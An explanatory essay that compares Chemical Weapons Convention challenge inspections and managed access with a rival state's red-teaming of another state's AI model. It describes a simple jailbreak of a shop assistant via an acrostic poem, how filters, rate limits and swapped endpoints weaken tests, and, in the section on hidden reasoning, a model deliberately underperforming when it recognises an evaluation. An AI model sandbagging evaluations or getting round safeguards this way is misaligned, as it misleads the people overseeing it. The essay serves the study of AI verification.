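# Chemical weapons inspections as a model for testing a rival state's AI: what host restrictions do to the evidence

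## Two inspection problems: a suspected chemical plant and a rival's AI model

Managed access is a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. When international inspectors visit a site that a state would rather keep private, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see and what the state may cover. A state that covers something must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion that prompted the inspection by other means.

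Governments that want assurance about each other's artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty. A state might let a rival's experts (the testers) attack one of its AI models to find out how it fails, but refuse to show them how the model works or share all of its output. Managed access is an obvious precedent for such a deal. Whether it is a good one depends on how much the testers can still learn under the limits set by the host, the state whose site or model is being examined.

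### The ban and the routine checks

The CWC came into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Under Article I of the treaty, as published in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member state promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it owns.

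A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. The same chemical can therefore be legal at one plant and a violation at another, so inspectors have to look at records, equipment and quantities as well as the chemical itself.

Most inspections are routine. Member states declare any chemical weapons they hold and the industrial plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals, and inspectors visit to confirm the declarations, not to investigate a suspected crime. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with very little peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A Schedule 1 plant gets at least 24 hours' notice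 of a routine inspection, a Schedule 2 plant 48 hours and a Schedule 3 plant 120 hours. The OPCW, in *Three Types of Inspections* (2014), counted more than 5,500 routine inspections between April 1997 and June 2014 and described them as cooperative events.

For undeclared plants, Article IX of the treaty provides the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that one member state requests because it suspects another. It can cover any site on the suspected state's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse it. No state had requested one by the time of the OPCW's 2014 account, so the procedure below comes from the treaty and from rehearsals.

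### A challenge inspection from request to report

The requesting state sends its request at the same time to the OPCW's Director-General, who runs the inspectors, and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request names the suspected state, the point of entry where the team will arrive (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach with the information behind it. The requesting state need not hand over secret intelligence, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The state can also withhold the location at this stage, which gives the host less time to prepare the building to be inspected.

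The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must vote against the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and neither of the two states concerned may take part in the decision. The drafters deliberately made inspections hard to stop. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether an inspection should happen. The United States and others wanted inspections to go ahead automatically, and the short deadline and large majority gave them most of what they wanted.

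Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable from here. The host learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry. The team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the host. The requesting state can send an observer if the host agrees, but the observer only advises and enters the site only as far as the host allows. In a test of a rival's AI model, by contrast, the testers would work for one of the two rival states.

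The next step is to set the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors want to examine. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the line the requesting state drew or propose another that encloses all of the first. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of arrival. If the two sides still disagree, they may keep negotiating there for up to 72 hours, after which the host's line becomes final.

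*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, mentions two reasons a host might draw a wider perimeter. A wider perimeter keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they watch the exits. It also spreads their search over a larger area, which has more places to hide things.

The host must give access within the perimeter the requesting state asked for no later than 108 hours after the team arrives, which is the sum of the 36 and 72 hours. If the team lands at noon on a Monday, it must reach the site by midnight on Tuesday, but it may have to wait until midnight on Friday to go in. Including the 12 hours' notice, the host can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and opening it. That is close to the 123 hours' warning given for a routine inspection of a Schedule 3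 plant, according to the US government's commentary. A declared site under challenge must open much faster, in most cases within 27 hours of the team's arrival.

The treaty limits what a host can do with this time. The host must begin logging vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may inspect departing trucks, subject to negotiation, but not staff or private cars. Tucker points out that someone could therefore remove incriminating documents by car.

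Managed access applies within the perimeter. The inspectors propose a plan, and the two sides negotiate which places the team enters, which samples it takes and which records it reads. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment. The inspection lasts at most 84 consecutive hours, or three and a half days, unless the host agrees to more.

The inspection team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The host can ask the OPCW to remove confidential material that does not concern chemical weapons. In the report, the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this enabled them to do their job. They do not rule on guilt. The Council reviews their findings, but on the US reading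 it has no special power to rule on compliance either, because the negotiators left each government to judge for itself. An inspection's success therefore depends on whether its evidence persuades other governments, including the one that originally suspected a violation.

### Testing a model by attacking it

The AI models that most concern governments are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train these models on large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody can yet tell from the weights everything a model will do, so people learn much of it by testing the model.

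In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a model to find inputs that make it fail or misbehave. Suppose a shop tells its chat assistant never to reveal the staff discount code. A tester asks for the code and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a poem about spring in which the first letters of the lines spell out the code, and the assistant writes it. An ordinary customer might never have found this weakness. A rival state's testers would work the same way but look for something worse, such as detailed help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

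Testers usually reach the model through an endpoint, a network address where they send inputs and receive outputs. The model itself runs on the host's computers, perhaps on another continent. Testers who see only the inputs and outputs have black-box access. With white-box access, they also see the weights and the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. They can use these to search for damaging inputs by calculation rather than guesswork, and to look for signs of behaviour that has not yet appeared in the outputs. A host might also grant access between these levels, for example by withholding the weights but revealing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

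White-box access gives testers the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A state that regards its best model as a military or commercial asset is very unlikely to give them to a rival, and is more likely to offer black-box access through an endpoint. Even then, the host can restrict what the testers get, and three restrictions matter most.

The first is the filtered output, a response that another program has blocked, shortened or altered before the tester sees it. Suppose the shop adds a second program that deletes any reply containing the discount code before it reaches the customer. The poem never arrives, and the tester may not be able to tell whether the model declined to write it or the filter deleted it. If the shop always runs the filter, her test still shows how the shop's service behaves, though it reveals little about the model underneath. If the shop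 switches the filter on only for her visit, the test misleads her about both.

A rate limit caps how many queries testers can send per minute or hour. Hosts have legitimate reasons to set one, since every query uses computing power and a large number of queries can help an outsider imitate the model. But red-teamers rarely succeed on the first attempt. They vary the wording, see what changes and try again, and automated attacks repeat this thousands of times. At ten queries a minute, a team working around the clock for the 84 hours of a challenge inspection could send 50,400 queries, which may or may not be enough to find a failure, depending on how rare it is.

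A curated endpoint, which the host prepares for the test, may not serve the model that is in use. The host might connect it to an older version, to one with extra safety training, or to the right model with added instructions to be careful. Chemical inspectors have some protection against being taken to the wrong site. Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's annex lets them use location-finding equipment and check landmarks against a map. Testers at an endpoint receive only text, which gives them no comparable way to confirm which model produced it.

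### Honest secrets and guilty ones

A host that restricts access may only be protecting legitimate secrets. At a commercial chemical site, the research laboratories and pilot plants are generally the most sensitive areas, because a competitor could learn a new process just by looking at them. Military sites hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI developer needs to protect its model weights and training methods, and perhaps also the details of its safeguards, which an attacker could use to get around them.

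A guilty host can give all the same reasons. The treaty forbids a state to use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation, but the US government's commentary adds that a state need not disclose its reason for invoking that right. An innocent host protecting a patentable process and a guilty host hiding a production line for nerve agent can therefore refuse access in the same words. A refusal is evidence of guilt only if guilty hosts refuse more often than innocent ones, and inspectors have little ground for assuming that they do when every host has secrets worth keeping. Tucker reports that inspectors grow suspicious anyway when the restrictions look excessive, so an innocent host can also come under suspicion for protecting its secrets.

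Some host states do hide chemical weapons from inspectors, as Syria did. It joined the CWC in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. In May 2026, well after President Bashar al-Assad fell, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that he had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

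A government may not know that its AI model will help with a cyberattack when asked in a certain way, because its own testers never tried that wording. This problem is mostly absent from chemical inspections, since a government that runs a secret nerve-agent plant presumably knows about it. The government's assurances about its model can therefore be sincere but wrong, and restrictions it imposed in good faith can keep the rival's testers from finding what its own testers missed.

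If the testers find nothing, that null result is evidence only to the extent that the test would have exposed a failure had there been one. A filter, a rate limit or a substituted model can each lower the chance of detecting a failure, perhaps by an amount only the host can know. How much does a null result under restrictions show, compared with one under full access?

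## The treaty's managed-access rules, applied clause by clause to AI testing

The CWC's managed-access rules, in paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, let a host keep some secrets in return for other evidence, so that the inspection is still worth holding. This exchange could work for some parts of an AI test, but it assumes that the host's secrets are separate from the evidence the inspectors want, and in an AI model the two often overlap.

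None of these rules binds AI developers today. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the OPCW cannot make a company submit its model evaluations or disclose its red-teaming results. Two states that wanted to test each other's models would have to write their own agreement. Article IX of the CWC allows something similar for chemical weapons, since any two members may arrange inspections between themselves to settle doubts about compliance.

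### What a host owes in return for secrecy

The host negotiates access under an obligation in paragraph 41 to allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may also do what is necessary to protect national security. It may not use either ground to hide a violation, but inspectors will struggle to enforce that ban because a host that is hiding one can give the same reasons as a host that is not.

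Paragraph 42, which obliges the host to address the suspicion by alternative means, is therefore more useful in practice. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room because it contains a secret radar, it might let them look in from the doorway, show them the delivery records or let them take a sample from the drain outside. Article IX adds that the host must consult the team and try to agree with it on how to establish the facts. The host only has to try, so if it makes a reasonable effort and still fails to remove the suspicion, it has not broken any rule.

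The host of an AI test might refuse to show the weights and offer its own test results instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States give such self-reported results very little value on their own. They rate staff interviews and whistleblower protection more highly, which need no new technology. Staff can only report what they know, so interviews could help if the rival suspects the host of concealing a dangerous model, but they would do little to expose a failure that nobody has found yet.

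Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and go further only as necessary. This hinders them little at a chemical site, because they may learn which building to ask for by walking around the outside. AI testers following the same rule would start with the model's answers and ask for its internal activity later. If the answers revealed nothing, the testers would have no finding to justify the request, even though the best reason to make it is that the model may have a failure its answers don't reveal.

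Chemical inspectors can collect one kind of evidence without negotiating for it. As soon as they reach the perimeter, they may take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around it. The nearest AI equivalent is testing a product on sale to the public, which a rival can do without asking. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that American AI companies officially bar users in China, yet Chinese researchers reach the models through overseas proxies. A host would find it hard to tailor such a product to unknown testers. Rivals cannot test a military model this way if it has no public version.

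### Seven protective measures

Paragraph 48 lists seven ways for a host to protect its secrets. The list is not exhaustive, so a host can propose others. Each of the seven has a rough equivalent in AI testing.

| Measure in paragraph 48 | Nearest restriction in an AI test |
|---|---|
| (a) Remove sensitive papers from offices | Withhold training records and the developer's standing instructions to the model |
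| (b) Shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Withhold the weights |
| (c) Shroud computers and electronic systems | Keep testers away from the servers and the code that runs the model |
| (d) Log off computers and turn off data displays | Hide the model's written reasoning and its word probabilities |
| (e) Limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Filter the outputs |
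| (f) Let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings | Cap the number of queries |
| (g) In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas | Let one tester see what the rest of the team may not |

A host can remove papers from an office without changing the plant, but the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, affects the model's behaviour. If the host removes it for secrecy, the testers get a model that behaves differently from the one in use. The host can avoid this by leaving the prompt in place and hiding only its text.

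Inspectors can still see the size of a shrouded reactor and the pipes running into it. Paragraph 50 suggests that the host lift part of the cover, or let inspectors look into a closed room from its entrance, to show that nothing forbidden is inside. A host could similarly reveal a small part of a model's weights, but testers would learn almost nothing about what the model can do from a few thousand numbers out of billions.

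The rule that lets a host shroud its computers also carries over poorly to AI testing. If a chemical plant covers its control computers, inspectors can still examine the tanks and drains. In an AI test, the computers contain the system under inspection, so if the host covers them, testers can examine only the system's text output.

Turning off a data display resembles hiding a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the host can pass on only the answer. Inspectors who cannot read a tank's temperature may still be able to sample its contents, but testers may have no substitute for the hidden steps. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model may deliberately underperform during an evaluation. Its reasoning might show that it had recognised the test, while its answer would just look weak.

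The limit on sample analysis works in the opposite direction from an ordinary output filter, although it looks like the closest match. If an inspector wipes the inside of a pipe, the analysis allowed under this restriction shows only listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It hides everything else, including the plant's secret product. Inspectors can do this with software that conceals part of the result, a practice known as blinding. An AI company's filter usually blocks dangerous text and lets harmless text through, whereas a filter that followed the treaty would show the testers every dangerous passage and hide the rest.

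Letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings works because the host must give them a map of every structure on the site. If they enter 10 of 40 buildings, they know they have seen a quarter. Nobody can make such a map of a language model's possible inputs, so testers can't tell what share they have covered. A cap on queries may also stop testers when they are close to finding something.

Admitting a single inspector fits AI testing better. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors access to the code where secure hardware is not available, though they warn of privacy and security risks. But a single tester given access to the weights would need time, software and a good deal of computing power to learn anything from them, whereas a chemist can glance into a room and tell her colleagues whether it contains a reactor.

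Paragraph 49 requires the host to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that anything it has covered is not used for the suspected purpose. An AI agreement could extend this rule to blocked responses by letting the testers choose some at random and read them in full. A host could accept that if it had blocked the responses to protect a trade secret, but it would probably refuse if it had blocked them because they contained working instructions for an attack.

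### Covering a model and changing it

The seven measures let the host hide things or limit where inspectors look, but none lets it alter the object under inspection. A dishonest host could still clean out a plant before the inspectors enter, though chemicals leave traces that a sample may reveal. A developer could likewise replace the model behind an endpoint, and the new model's text may contain no trace of the old one.

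Developers also change their models for ordinary reasons, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often do so after giving a model to outside evaluators and before releasing it to customers. A fair test can therefore give the wrong impression of the released version.

Testers could look for such changes by repeating some of their questions on the public service and comparing the results. This requires no special hardware, but it works only if there is a public service, and two models that give the same answers to a hundred questions may differ on the next one. Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure records of every change to a model and attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which model it is running.

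The treaty has no ready-made wording for this problem. Two states would have to agree which version the testers will attack, which filters will run alongside it and whether the host may change either during the test. They could set these terms in an advance agreement. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex, on protecting information, already provides for agreements on individual facilities that specify the areas inspectors may enter, the samples they may take and the records they may read.

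### Secrets that are also evidence

Paragraph 48 lets the host protect information only if it is "not related to chemical weapons". The drafters assumed that inspectors and hosts could usually tell the difference. Suppose a paint company with a secret catalyst is accused of making nerve agent. It can cover the catalyst and let inspectors test the pipes for nerve agent, so they can check the accusation without learning the recipe for the paint.

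Some technologies are harder to inspect without exposing unrelated secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study why states can monitor some weapons more easily than others. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Inspectors have to go in to find out what the fermenter is making, and they may learn about those processes too.

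Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the same ideas to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. He finds that their civilian and military uses are generally hard to tell apart. A model trained to help diagnose patients could also help army doctors decide whom to treat first. Inspectors who confirmed that the model was good at medicine would not learn from this how its owner intends to use it.

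Red-teaming poses a further problem because the same part of a model can be both secret and evidence. The same weights let a model find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it and for an attacker, so the host cannot hide the weights behind the first ability while showing those behind the second. A model's reasoning may show how it reached a dangerous answer, but a rival could also use that reasoning to train an imitation. MacCarthy writes that US authorities have accepted industry reports of Chinese developers stealing American models, so an American host would probably take that risk seriously.

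The details of a filter raise the same conflict. Testers need to know what it blocks to judge how the model would behave without it, and an attacker needs the same information to get around it. If the host discloses some of these details, much as paragraph 50 suggests partly removing a cover, it reveals part of the secret along with the evidence.

How much these restrictions matter depends on what the two states want to establish. If they want to judge a public service, outputs that have passed through its usual filter are enough, and the host can keep the weights hidden. Those outputs don't show what the model could do for the host's own government, which can run it without the filter.

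Daley proposes that any monitoring system should let the parties separate compliance information from everything else, and let the host check what the monitors collected. He calls this filterability. He has AI chip monitoring in mind, and even there he considers filterability unproven against a determined state. For example, a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A host that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

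### A list of chemicals and an open range of failures

A host can limit chemical analysis to listed substances because the treaty provides a list, but that list has gaps. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), the treaty's schedules classify chemicals by their two-dimensional structure. Computers can now search millions of molecules for ones that resemble known agents in three-dimensional shape but belong to new chemical classes. Making such a compound as a weapon would still be illegal, since the ban covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are listed. But a host that limited the analysis to listed chemicals could keep inspectors from detecting it.

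Member states can update the schedules, but they do so slowly. The OPCW's text of the treaty includes changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty came into force. With AI, they would have much less time. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. Their article came out of a research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026.

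Two states could still agree on a list of forbidden outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or code for attacking a power grid. A filter could then report only whether a response contained anything on the list. That would protect many of the host's secrets, but it would hide any failures neither state had thought to include.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that chemical inspectors ask whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. They overstate the contrast a little, because chemical inspectors already have to consider purpose, which determines whether many industrial chemicals are legal. But a chemical inspector can start with a laboratory result that a second laboratory can check.

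Suppose testers get a model to give six of the eight steps for making a toxin. They still have to decide whether those steps are correct, how hard it would be to work out the other two, and how much of the answer was already in textbooks. The host's experts could read the same transcript and conclude that it contains nothing to worry about.

### The team, the observer and the report

The CWC puts a neutral body, the OPCW, between the two states. The treaty bars both states' nationals from the inspection team and forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government. The requesting state may send an observer, who can be its own national or someone from a third country. The host should normally accept the observer, and if it refuses, the final report must record the refusal. During the inspection the observer may contact the requesting state's embassy at any time, and the team must keep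 the observer informed of its findings. So the requesting state learns the results quickly, but its own people do not collect the evidence.

A deal between two rivals would probably not follow this pattern. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. However, international bodies handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for checking a challenge, compared with 21% of all arrangements. This suggests that states have tended to use a neutral body when one of them accuses another, though 13 is a small number and the count doesn't measure how well any of the arrangements worked.

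A neutral team also makes it easier to protect secrets. Under the Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they come across. They must not disclose confidential information, even after their employment ends, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General can punish a breach and, in a serious case, waive the offender's immunity from prosecution. A host may also protect its own secrets, provided it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance.

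A rival's testers could not credibly promise confidentiality as OPCW inspectors do, because they work for the government that the host most wants to keep its secrets from. Their findings may also be useful to that government. A tester who discovers how to make a model write a cyberattack can reuse the method, whereas detecting nerve agent does not give an inspector a weapon. The tester might even report that she found nothing and keep the method for later. The host and any third country reading her report therefore have a reason to doubt a null result that they would not have if it came from an OPCW inspector.

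Testers also risk revealing secrets, because the host can read every input they send to its computers and learn what their state knows about weapons or hacking. Scher and Thiergart therefore say a test must protect the evaluators' questions as well as the developer's weights. Testers who fear exposure may leave out their best questions, and the host could then pass a weaker test without restricting anything.

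Paragraph 59, which requires inspectors to report how much access they received, would be easier to adopt. The final report goes to all member states, while the detailed information stays with the OPCW. An AI report could state the rate limit, the filters in use and the number of responses the host blocked. But chemical inspectors can see a shroud or a locked door, whereas AI testers may not notice a filter or a replaced model. The host would have to declare these restrictions, and the testers would need a way to check the declaration.

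### What the published proposals would inspect

Most proposals to borrow inspection rules for AI concern computing sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking the chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. Inspectors would learn how a state had used its chips without needing to attack the finished model.

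*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. One is a short-notice inspection of a data centre, modelled on the OPCW's. The inspectors might get enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see what tasks the computers were performing. Managed access suits this purpose well because inspectors can check the amount of computing without seeing its content, whereas red-teaming has to examine the content. The paper also describes visits to developers, in which inspectors would review code and check the developers' safety evaluations, but it leaves the verification of agreements on model evaluations to future work.

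*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by much the same team, uses the OPCW as one of five case studies. It recommends balancing transparency and secrecy, and accepts that states may justifiably protect the weights of highly dangerous models. It does not explain how a rival could test such a model while the weights stayed secret.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states may be unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. No state had requested a challenge inspection by the time *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) was published. But most of the data would concern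 the amount of computing, even though Andersson Sundén and colleagues say inspectors need to determine whether a capability is dangerous.

Daley's proposal in the US national security magazine War on the Rocks has the same scope. China and the United States would declare large training runs, and a joint body would ask for managed access when the records suggested cheating. He acknowledges that this would monitor a warning sign, not capability itself. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the declaration and inspection of 97 chemical weapons production facilities as a precedent and would place nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities.

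Two proposals come closer to testing how a model behaves. One of them, *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German-language article in IPG-Journal, argues that states need to submit only the models and datasets most likely to pose security risks, and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. But if the host chose which models to submit, it could leave out the one its rival was worried about.

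Scher and Thiergart want evaluators to know that they have the right model, both sides to keep their secrets, and the test to measure what it claims to. They consider the first two largely solved in theory for basic evaluations, though current hardware may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. The third needs substantial scientific progress. They add that a fixed set of questions may not be enough, and that evaluators may have to retrain the model or examine its internal activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both states trust and neither controls alone.

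## What trial inspections and exercises found

Before the CWC existed, several governments rehearsed its inspections on their own territory. One team played the host and covered what it wanted to protect, while another played the inspectors and tried to work out what the site was for. No state had requested a real challenge inspection by 2025, so these rehearsals are the closest thing to an experiment on how much inspectors can learn when a host restricts them.

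### From "anywhere, any time" to managed access

The negotiators started from a much stricter idea. In 1984 George Bush, then US vice-president, demanded inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal" in an address to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the CWC (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The U.S. Army later maintained that this phrase went well beyond what the United States had meant. The 1984 US draft would have given inspectors unimpeded access to places under the government's control. A British proposal in 1986 supplied most of the concept that the conference went on to discuss, according to *Disarmament policy*, a minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament.

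Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, lists nuclear missile assembly plants, communications facilities and military command complexes among the possible targets of inspections "anywhere". Graham Cooper, who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, pointed out that a government might keep the existence of a site secret, but could not plausibly go on denying it once another state had asked to inspect the place. By August 1990 the negotiators had agreed to replace the term "challenge inspection" with "inspection on request", although the finished treaty went back to the older term.

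In 1991 the United States gave up its original position and joined Britain, Japan and Australia in proposing managed access, with up to six and a half days for negotiation. The Los Angeles Times reported that France and Canada led the opposition with the support of most developed countries, while China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, objected that the United States was losing its chance to get into sites in the developing world. Any rule that allowed American bases to conceal their secrets would also allow other states' bases to do so.

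The British government also became less definite. In July 1991 a member of Parliament asked whether it still supported inspections at any time and place, without a right of refusal. The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that intrusive inspections would be essential, but he did not repeat the slogan about any time and place (Hansard, 1991).

The final treaty gives the host up to about five days to prepare. In Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, cites experts who think this compromise may be acceptable because traces of a chemical agent survive in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. On this view, the delay matters less than whether the inspectors can reach the vessel.

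### Six British inspections

Britain ran practice inspections while the convention was still being negotiated. In June 1989 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that, as far as he knew, it was the first country to do so (Hansard, 1989). Over two years the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites. Their main purpose was to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). The government submitted the results to the negotiating conference in July 1990 in a paper titled *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

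The early inspections went badly. The hosts made the inspectors argue for each bit of access, and Cooper reports that the inspectors grew increasingly frustrated. Sometimes they finally got into a building the hosts had resisted opening and found it empty. This tended to make them more suspicious, and they demanded still more access.

The British teams then devised random selective access, in which the host limits how much of a site inspectors enter but lets them choose which parts. When they used it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors pick 20% of the storage bunkers. The inspectors then waited outside while the hosts covered sensitive features, and checks on everyone going in and out ensured that nobody removed anything. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors learned what was in those bunkers without learning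 how many weapons the whole station held.

But they could not test what was inside the weapons. Portable equipment that can identify a munition's contents through its casing became available only later. Cooper thought this equipment would have made it simple to show that the payloads were not chemical.

A second site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, some of which cut across rooms, and offered the inspectors access to up to 20% of them. Within each zone, they shrouded objects that they considered too small to hold anything relevant to the treaty. They divided the most sensitive zones into sub-zones and offered access to a percentage of those. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out the building's purpose or the quantities of material in it.

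Cooper concluded that inspectors' free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. That conclusion is too strong, because if inspectors enter 8 of 40 zones, a host hiding weapons in only one zone has an 80% chance of escaping detection. His conclusion holds only if a guilty host would never accept a 20% risk of exposure. The hosts also drew the zones themselves, which would let a dishonest host put everything incriminating in one zone.

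The exercises were better at testing whether a host could protect its secrets than whether inspectors could find a violation. Cooper describes no case in which the hosts hid a chemical weapon, or a stand-in for one, to see whether the inspectors would find it. The protective measures still went into the treaty. His December 1990 article had already recommended four of the seven listed in paragraph 48, including shrouding and random selection, so much of that list describes what had worked for hosts.

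France held a trial inspection at one of its own army ammunition depots in June 1990, though it called the depot "not particularly sensitive", according to the journal that published Cooper's article. CBW Events' document catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists reports from 1991 on two joint British and German inspections and on practice inspections at civil chemical plants.

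### Advice for hosts and inspectors

John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the British trials at the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited. His first lesson for hosts was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if they prepare carefully. Most security officers would instinctively disagree, but evidence from the two nuclear sites supports him. However, "some form of access" may mean only a view from a doorway, which can leave the inspectors' question unanswered.

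Cooper advises the host to decide, long before any inspection, the smallest part of a missile, an aircraft or a room that it has to hide. The host can first offer more restricted access, which may satisfy the inspectors, and then make concessions until it reaches that limit. Inspectors who accept the first offer therefore see less than the host was willing to show them. AI testers should likewise expect a host's first proposal for a rate limit or a filter to be stricter than the host would ultimately accept.

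Cooper and Walker both recommend that hosts cooperate, and Cooper is frank that this serves the hosts' interests. Helpful hosts get inspectors off the site sooner, and inspectors who have received convincing answers handle other secrets more tactfully. Walker warns that inspectors in the trials became suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful, because they felt led. They also became suspicious when hosts resisted, so their suspicion depended heavily on the hosts' manner, which a guilty host can practise.

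Walker's advice to inspectors partly addresses this problem. He tells them to look for evidence to corroborate whatever the host says, follow paper trails and ask about anything that doesn't fit. He also tells them to rank their targets, because the 84 hours run continuously, and not to let the use of equipment dominate the inspection.

The host's opening briefing also matters. In routine inspections and exercises, chemical companies gave some of the best briefings. The worst came during exercises at US military sites, where officials tended to say as little as possible.

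### An imaginary suspect

Twenty-eight experts from eight countries attended the workshop in Washington in May 2002. The organisers, from a research centre in Monterey, California, wanted to know what would happen during an inspection of a large, complicated site. They wrote a scenario in which the United States accuses an imaginary country, Erehwon, of making nerve agent at a chemical complex with about 50 buildings. The experts discussed each stage from the points of view of the inspectors, the two governments and the press. The workshop's findings are expert judgements rather than the results of an actual inspection, though several draw on real exercises.

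Erehwon obeys most of the rules but still obstructs the inspectors. It sends all the workers home, saying this will give the team more freedom. The inspectors then have only the manager to interview, and they lose time because the keys to several buildings are hard to find. When they ask to sample some drums of what looks like chemical waste, Erehwon refuses and offers them samples of the waste-treatment plant's outflow instead. They find no banned chemicals in the outflow, but they still know little about what is in the drums.

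By the end, the inspectors have had some access to every building but still have unanswered questions. Erehwon declares itself innocent, calls the inspection abusive and demands compensation. The scenario never reveals whether Erehwon was making nerve agent.

According to the workshop summary, managed access offers inspectors "few if any benefits" and only the host asks for it, though some people present it as a cure-all. The experts also disliked blinding because they thought it made chemical analysis much less useful.

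This judgement is fair if managed access is compared with full access, but the negotiators in 1991 were unlikely to agree on full access. A treaty without managed access might have given inspectors no right to enter a military site. The summary also accepts some uses of managed access. At a secret pilot plant, for example, most of the team could wait at the door while one inspector walked through to check for weapons. Inspectors can suggest such arrangements, and the experts interpret the rules as allowing a host to use a technique only if the team agrees.

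In a British mock inspection, the hosts went too far in restricting an observer. The person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect and pursued it energetically. To stop him, the hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and angrily accused them of hiding essential information.

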